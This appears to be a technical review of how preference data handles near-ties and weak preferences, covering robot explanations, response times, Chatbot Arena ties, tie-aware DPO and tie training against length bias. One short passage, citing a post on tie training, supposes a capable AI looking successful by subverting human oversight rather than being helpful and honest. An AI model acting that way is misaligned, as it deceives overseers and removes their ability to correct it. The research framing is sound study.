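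Merker and colleagues use words instead of highlights, and they tested the words separately. Their robot first learns from demonstrations, in which people tend to neglect some features. Someone steering a robot arm that carries coffee may keep it clear of the laptop but forget about the person sitting nearby. The program identifies the neglected features and discards what it had inferred about them. It keeps what it learned about the other relevant features and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. Selecting questions by information gain then favours pairs that differ in the neglected features. Before the questions, the robot can also explain that its estimate for a feature, such as the distance to the human, is uncertain and ask the person to focus on that feature.

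Twelve people tried four versions of the method, with corrected or uncorrected starting beliefs and with or without explanations. In each version, they answered ten questions for each of two tasks. Correcting the starting beliefs and adding explanations each significantly improved the movements that scored highest under the learned reward (p < 0.001 for each), and together they helped more than their separate effects would predict. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer (p = 0.002) and reduced the workload (p = 0.002). But explanations didn't significantly improve how well people felt they could express themselves, and people showed no significant preference when they ranked the four versions.

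The simulations were less favourable to explanations. With uncorrected beliefs, explanations made the final result worse than having none, even though they named exactly the right features. Much of this may be due to differences between simulated users and real people. Without an explanation, a simulated user weighs every feature according to the logistic model, so telling it to attend to one feature just removes information. A real person can't keep track of everything in two moving scenes, and may gain more from an explanation than the simulated user loses.

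### Bringing out a preference or steering it

An explanation can reveal a preference the owner already has if they hadn't noticed that one mug passes closer to a person. But if they had noticed and thought the laptop mattered more, the same explanation may lead them to answer as though the laptop didn't matter more.

Merker and colleagues' program allows for this. After an explanation, it assumes that people ignore every feature except the ones named, and it updates its estimates for those alone. Suppose someone gives distance from people and distance from the laptop a weight of 1 each. One movement stays 3 units further from people than the other but goes 5 units closer to the laptop. Someone who considers only distance from people, as instructed, picks this movement 95 times in 100, while someone who weighs both features picks it only 12 times in 100. The correct interpretation of the answer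 therefore depends on which of these the person did. If they weighed both features, they will usually pick the other movement, and the program will treat that choice as evidence that they want the robot closer to people.

People may well not fully follow the instruction to focus on the named feature. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise it over the others, and another liked balancing them. Even if people complied perfectly, the program couldn't learn from answers about one feature how to trade it off against the rest. In simulations with one neglected feature, explanations helped at first, but the results then got worse as the program gave that feature too much weight. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the instruction as the program learns, though they haven't tested this.

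Their user study can't show whether explanations create preferences, because the researchers told everyone beforehand to keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and avoid the laptop and the human. The explanations always named the correct feature, so they only reminded people of a goal they already had. At home, an owner who has never thought about the height of the robot's elbow might decide that it matters because the robot keeps asking about it.

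One could test for this by naming a feature people don't care about and checking whether the program learns a weight for it. The same doubt applies to FARPLS. Labels might become more consistent because people apply their own criteria better, or because they all follow the highlights. Feature queries carry less of this risk because they list the features without recommending one, though a long list may still suggest considerations people wouldn't have thought of.

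### Timing the answer

A program can use response times as a rough measure of preference strength, because people tend to answer faster when the reward gap is large. This takes no extra effort from the person, unlike setting a slider.

In the simplest drift-diffusion model, where noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a boundary, the calculation is short. Count a choice of the better option as +1 and a choice of the worse one as −1, and average over many answers to the same question. Then divide by the average decision time, expressed as a fraction of the time for an exact tie:

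average choice / relative decision time = reward gap / 2

At a gap of 4, the average choice is 0.96 and the relative time is 0.48, and dividing the first by the second gives 2. At a gap of 8, the figures are 1.00 and 0.25, which gives 4. It would be hard to tell these two gaps apart from ten choices without the times, though the times barely help for near-ties.

The calculation depends on measuring only the time spent deciding. Suppose an exact tie takes two seconds to decide, so the gaps of 4 and 8 take about 1 second and half a second. If the clock also runs while the person watches two 1.5-second clips, every answer takes three seconds longer. A program that doesn't subtract those seconds estimates the gaps as 1.0 and 1.1, which makes them look almost equal. A distraction can have the same effect. If someone looks at their phone for 30 seconds during one of ten answers, the average also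 rises by three seconds.

With text, reading time replaces watching time, and it varies with the length of the answers and the reader's speed. The loss in *Preference Learning with Response Time* guards only against small timing errors, not a 30-second interruption. *ResponseRank* uses response times only to rank preferences by strength, and compares those times only within groups of similar answers, so that a slow reader's preferences don't look weaker than a fast reader's.

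In the FARPLS formative study, the fastest participant took 6 minutes to compare 36 pairs and the slowest took 22, or about 10 and 37 seconds per pair. Reward gaps are unlikely to explain most of that difference. In the larger study, the new interface made people both slower and more consistent, presumably because they were looking at more of the information it showed. A program that treated every slow answer as a weak preference would therefore have misinterpreted these more consistent answers.

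## Near-ties in preference data for language models

The two chatbot answers that an annotator compares often come from the same model, or from models trained on much the same text, so in many comparisons they are about equally good. Developers have to decide whether annotators can report this and what to do with the reports.

### Recording a weak preference

For Llama 2, in 2023, Meta made annotators choose one answer and then grade the choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (or unsure). An annotator who saw no difference still had to name a winner, but could use the lowest grade to mark the choice as close to a guess. Meta used the grades by training the reward model to leave a larger gap between the two answers' scores when the preference was stronger. For Llama 3, in 2024, Meta kept four grades but trained only on pairs given one of the top two.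 It also stopped training for larger gaps, because doing so helped less as the data grew.

Discarding pairs with weak preference grades removes most of the guesses, but also the pairs that could teach a reward model to distinguish between two good answers. That ability presumably matters more as models improve.

Other datasets record ties differently. In Nvidia's HelpSteer2, annotators score each answer from 0 to 4 on qualities such as helpfulness. Two answers that both get a 3 are tied on that quality, even if the annotator slightly preferred one of them. In MultiPref, a 2024 dataset, four annotators compare each pair, and each can declare a tie.

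Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* that annotators who agree on which answer is better may still give inconsistent scores. One annotator's "slightly better" may be another's "better", so a rule that discards weak grades will discard more judgements from some annotators than from others.

### Ties in Chatbot Arena

The largest public record of ties comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors write a prompt and compare answers from two anonymous models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes its four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. A vote for "both are bad" means that both rewards are low, but a logistic model can't use this information because it depends only on the difference between the rewards.

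Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, examined the 34 Arena model pairs with at least 200 decisive votes (votes for one side or the other). The median tie rate was 11.4 per cent across all the pairs and 21.1 per cent among closely matched pairs, where the stronger model won at most 60 per cent of the decisive votes. Across all the pairs, the tie rate had a correlation of −0.575 with the winning margin, defined as the stronger model's share of decisive votes minus one half.

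We would expect this if people declare ties when they see little difference. The exact figures are less certain, because only six of the 34 pairs were closely matched. If the 34 pairs were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation would run from about −0.76 to −0.29, but they aren't independent because they share models.

Ties also affect how many votes an evaluation needs. Lee's rule for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a real difference is

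decisive votes needed ≈ 2.63 / margin²

A model that wins 56 per cent of decisive votes has a margin of 0.06, so showing that it is better takes about 730 decisive votes. The rule leaves out tied votes, so it understates the total number of votes the evaluation needs.

To measure the effect, Lee recalculated the margins with each tie counted as half a vote for each model. The margin at the 10th percentile, where only a tenth of pairs are closer, fell from 0.133 to 0.105, and the number of votes needed rose from 186 to 300. (The paper's main table gives 0.082 for what appears to be the same percentile, and 186 and 300 are both about a quarter higher than the rule gives.)

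The increase from 186 to 300 votes is too large because Lee's rule treats every vote as noisy as a coin flip, but a tie, counted as half a vote, adds no noise. The fall in the margin implies a tie rate of about 21 per cent, so getting 186 decisive votes takes about 235 votes in total, an increase of about a quarter rather than three fifths.

Lee found close matches elsewhere too, including 41 per cent of model pairs on a site for comparing code. But a pair needed only ten decisive votes to be included. A model that would win 70 per cent of votes in the long run wins between four and six out of ten about a third of the time, so some of those pairs probably looked close only because they had so few votes.

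### Easy prompts and equal models

Arena's leaderboard treats a tie as a sign that two models are equally good and moves their ratings closer together. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, argue that a tie more often means the prompt was easy. If someone asks for the capital of France, a weak model and a strong one will both get it right.

Researchers tested how updating ratings after draws affects prediction accuracy, using three Arena datasets with about 160,000 votes in total, of which 30 to 40 per cent were draws. Four rating systems predicted the result of each comparison before updating on it. When the systems skipped the updates for draws, their accuracy improved by an average of 0.5 to 3 per cent relative to their accuracy with those updates. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the improvement didn't come from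 using less data.

Tang and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The difference in rating between the two models being compared had almost no effect on draws, except in the tenth of comparisons where it was largest. Draws were 4 to 11 per cent less likely there.

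These results seem to contradict Lee's, but both can be right because the gap between the same two models' answers varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose the gaps have a standard deviation of 2 around the stronger model's average lead, and people declare a tie whenever the gap is below 1.

| Stronger model's average lead | Prompts on which its answer is better | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 38% |
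| 1 | 69% | 34% |
| 3 | 93% | 14% |

The tie rate barely changes among models of similar strength, but it falls a lot once some models are far ahead, as in Lee's sample, where the stronger model won 82 per cent of decisive votes in the median pair. The two studies may also have counted ties differently, since a draw rate of 30 to 40 per cent probably includes "both are bad" votes, while Lee's 11.4 per cent probably doesn't.

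Skipping draws can improve a rating system even if draws carry information, because the system may handle them badly. Elo, the system from competitive chess, counts a draw as half a win, and it gained the most from skipping them (3 per cent). TrueSkill, which has an explicit draw margin much like an indifference threshold, gained the least (0.5 per cent). This pattern suggests that the update rule explains at least part of the improvement.

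A tie on an easy prompt is a good label for training a reward model, because two correct answers to an easy question may well deserve the same score, regardless of which models wrote them.

### Training without the ties

Many preference datasets have no tie label. Liu and colleagues proved that if annotators instead flip a coin when two answers seem about equal, the learned reward gaps shrink. How much this matters depends on how many pairs are close. Liu and colleagues use estimates from ten reward models that earlier researchers trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a public set of more than 160,000 comparisons of chatbot answers. For 83.6 per cent of the pairs, the average estimated gap was between −0.6 and 2.94. In one pair, with an estimated gap of 0.003, a user wants help with a running routine. One answer asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of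 programme they want.

Their experiments mostly use an indifference threshold of about 1.6 (they write it as θ = 5). At that threshold, the model would learn a true gap of 1 as 0.58 and a gap of 2.94 as 2.09.

Liu and colleagues propose a correction for datasets without ties, but as printed it appears to adjust the model in the wrong direction. It takes the reward gap that the model currently assigns, estimates the larger true gap that would have shrunk to that size, and uses the larger gap in the logistic loss. If the true gap is 1, training on the labels moves the gap in the loss towards 0.58. The model's own gap then settles at 0.33, which is further from the true value than the 0.58 it would reach without the correction.

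The correction still raised a small model's accuracy on held-out comparisons from 53.3 to 60.4 per cent. But accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so it can't show whether the gaps between scores are the right size. For a larger model, Liu and colleagues used two other language models as judges. Excluding ties, the judges chose the corrected version's answers 55.8 and 53.7 per cent of the time.

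Another experiment trained on ties directly, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats an answer's reward as

β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model)

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. Liu and colleagues replaced DPO's logistic formula with the threshold formula. They had no human-labelled ties, which they call the main limitation of the work, so they asked two language models, Llama 3 and Qwen2, whether the answers in each HH-RLHF pair were equally good. Llama found 847 ties and Qwen 3,553, or about 0.5 and 2.2 per cent of the dataset. That is hard to square with a threshold of 1.6, at which people would call 58 per cent of pairs with a gap of 1 a tie.

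The tie-aware version's advantage over ordinary DPO grew with the share of tied pairs in the training data and was largest when every pair was a tie. This shows that training on annotators' guesses between tied answers is harmful, but not that ties taught the model anything about what people prefer. Before training, DPO's reward is zero for every answer, so the threshold formula already gives a tie its highest possible probability. A tie-aware model trained only on ties should therefore stay where it started, while ordinary DPO learns from whichever answer the original annotators happened to pick.

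Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, reached a similar result in translation and summarisation. They built two versions of DPO, one based on the threshold model and the other on Davidson's. Both could train on labelled ties without the loss of performance that the same pairs cause in ordinary DPO.

Researchers have also applied the threshold formula to video generation. In *Reward Lightning*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) report using it to train a reward model for videos, but the training loss they print has no term for ties. They credit the formula to an earlier video paper.

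### Margins that follow the strength of a preference

A margin is an amount the training loss subtracts from the reward gap before applying the logistic formula. If the model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, the loss is 0.13 without a margin, 0.31 with a margin of 1 and 1.31 with a margin of 3. A large margin makes the model keep widening a gap that would otherwise already give a low loss.

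Developers can set the margin from the annotator's grade, as Meta did for Llama 2. They can also multiply the loss by the strength of the preference, as in the scaled Bradley-Terry loss that Chittepu and colleagues take from Wang and colleagues (2025). If a near-tie has a strength of 0, the margin method treats it as an ordinary preference, so a guess still counts in full, whereas the scaled loss is 0 and the guess has no effect.

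Both methods need someone to rate the strength of a preference with a number. Chittepu and colleagues instead ask which of two preferences is stronger, much like the distinguishability queries for robots, except that the two pairs of responses can answer different prompts. The loss uses the current score gap in the weaker pair as the margin for the stronger pair. If the model scores the weaker pair 1.5 points apart, it has to score the stronger pair more than 1.5 points apart. The program holds the weaker pair's gap fixed during this step, because otherwise training could reduce the loss by reversing the weaker preference.

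The experiments used UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers scored by language models, and a program compared those scores to decide which preference was stronger. Chittepu and colleagues tried two ways of choosing which preferences to compare. One made each preference the stronger of the pair equally often. It predicted held-out preferences about 8 percentage points more accurately than the best of the alternatives, which included DPO with margins taken from the true scores. The other picked pairs at random, so near-ties were less often the stronger preference and had less influence. It predicted fewer preferences correctly but led the model to write better answers.

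The first method's gain in accuracy came from weak preferences, and it lost some accuracy on strong ones. If a model writes worse answers after learning to rank near-ties correctly, it may be better to let it rank some near-ties incorrectly. It isn't clear that the same would hold with human labels, since a program that reads off scores can readily distinguish two preferences of similar strength.

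### Training on deliberate ties

Some researchers create ties on purpose to stop a model from relying on superficial features. If annotators prefer correct answers, and the correct answers in the data tend to be longer, a model can predict many of the labels from length alone. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, trace this reliance on length to two causes. The chosen answers may be longer on average, which rewards length directly. Length may also vary with correctness from pair to pair, so the model attributes some of the effect of correctness to length. Both causes are properties of the data's source, so collecting more comparisons from the same source doesn't help.

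Their remedy, tie training, adds pairs that are equal in substance but differ in the superficial feature, and picks the winner of each by coin flip. If the model puts a gap of m between the two answers, its average loss on such a pair is

½ × log(1 + exp(−m)) + ½ × log(1 + exp(m))

The loss is 0.69 when the score gap m is 0 and 1.13 when m is 2. A model that scores the longer answer 2 points higher can reduce its loss only by narrowing the gap, and because the answers differ only in length, it must give length less weight.

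Coin-flip labels shrink the reward gaps for deliberate ties, just as they do when annotators are forced to guess. But the correct gap for a deliberate tie is zero, so the shrinkage corrects an error instead of causing one.

The post *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better* raises a concern that extends beyond long answers, and gives the example of apparent success. During training, the best way for an AI to look successful is usually to be helpful and honest. A more capable system might have other ways to look successful that are neither helpful nor honest, such as subverting human oversight.

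Tie training depends on someone being able to tell that two answers really are equal. A commenter on the post imagined judging answers with a careful but imperfect check. A reply agrees that tie training can't take the model beyond that check, though it would still reduce the model's reliance on cruder signs of quality. The same limit is a reason for caution about using annotators' "about equal" answers as training ties. An annotator impressed by length may call a long, mediocre answer equal to a short, good one, and training on that tie would teach the model the same bias.

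#### Choosing which ties to use

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, show that some ties are worth much more than others. If the model already gives both answers the same score, the pair teaches it nothing. The useful ties are the ones it gets most wrong, so their simplest rule picks the pairs with the largest predicted gaps. Under their assumptions, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to

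m × tanh(m / 2)

By this formula, a tie with a predicted gap of 2 helps about 12 times as much as one with a gap of 0.5. The formula gives only an average, and a single tie can increase the model's reliance on superficial features because the model also has to keep fitting the ordinary comparisons.

The researchers tested the rule on a small language model with two tasks. In one, the model recommends one of two hotels. Quality depends mainly on price, distance and star rating, but seven other details, such as the age of the building, correlate with quality in the training data. A tie pairs the better hotel with a copy that has those seven details replaced. In the other task, the safer of two answers is always the right choice and usually contains more emojis. A tie pairs the safer answer with a copy that has no emojis. The table shows accuracy on test data in which the misleading pattern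 is reversed.

| Task | 500 ties with the largest gaps | 500 random ties |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 92.1% | 74.6% |
| Emojis | 68.4% | 59.3% |

On hotels, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones, while on emojis it took 500 selected ties to do better than 750 random ones. The advantage of selecting ties shrinks as the program uses more of the available ties, and disappears when it uses them all.

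In both tasks the researchers knew which feature was misleading and could change it without affecting anything else. This is easy with emojis, but it is harder to shorten an answer without losing content, and harder still to remove flattery without changing the advice. Moya and colleagues leave open how to build reliable ties from natural data and how many to use.

*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) also points out that random labels on ties only dilute the bias in the ordinary pairs and don't cancel it. In a simple approximation, if the ties vary in length as much as the ordinary pairs do, adding one tie for every ordinary pair halves the weight on length, and adding nine cuts it to a tenth. The paper instead labels every tie in favor of the plainer answer and weights the ties so that their bias cancels the bias in the ordinary pairs at the start of training. Training can still credit style for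 the effect of correctness when the two go together, and training for too long could presumably leave the model with a bias against style.

### Split votes

Combined labels from several annotators can look like a tie even when none of them finds the two answers about equal. Suppose ten people compare a blunt answer with a gentle one. If all ten answer "about equal" and the program records each tie as half a vote, the average label is 0.5. If five strongly prefer the blunt answer and five strongly prefer the gentle one, the average is also 0.5. In both cases, a logistic reward model learns a reward gap of zero between the two answers.

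A majority vote has the opposite problem, because it gives a six-to-four split the same label as a unanimous choice. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note that votes are split on a substantial share of comparisons in several datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2 (*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*). Averaging the votes keeps some information about the disagreement, but a logistic model can represent disagreement only as a smaller reward gap.

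Their model gives each answer two numbers: an average reward and a spread, which is large if people disagree about it. The chance that someone prefers A to B is then

Φ((average of A − average of B) / √(spread of A² + spread of B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which has nearly the same shape as the logistic one. Comparisons alone can't determine both numbers. If seven people in ten prefer A, the averages might differ by 0.52 with a combined spread of 1, or by 5.2 with a combined spread of 10.

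Fang and colleagues add a rough label for each answer on its own: bad, normal or good. Suppose the cut-offs between labels are at −1 and 1. An answer with an average score of 0 and a spread of 0.5 is labelled "normal" about 95 per cent of the time. With the same average and a spread of 2, that falls to 38 per cent, and the rest of the labels are split equally between "good" and "bad". The two answers would tie in a vote, but the labels distinguish the one nearly everyone finds acceptable from the one that divides opinion.

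Fang and colleagues report better reward models, and better language models after training, on four datasets with split votes. However, they create the rough labels by sorting answers into three groups based on a single score for each, from another reward model or from judges. A divisive answer then gets one label, often "normal", which doesn't record that people disagreed. The learned spread may partly reflect how hard the score is to predict.

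It would be simpler to keep each annotator's vote and give everyone a tie button. Ten ties would then look different in the data from a five-to-five split. Without the button, ten indifferent people who guess will also split about five to five, and their individual votes will look the same as those of two groups with firm, opposing opinions. Asking the same people again would help, since people with firm opinions should repeat their answers much more often than people who guess.
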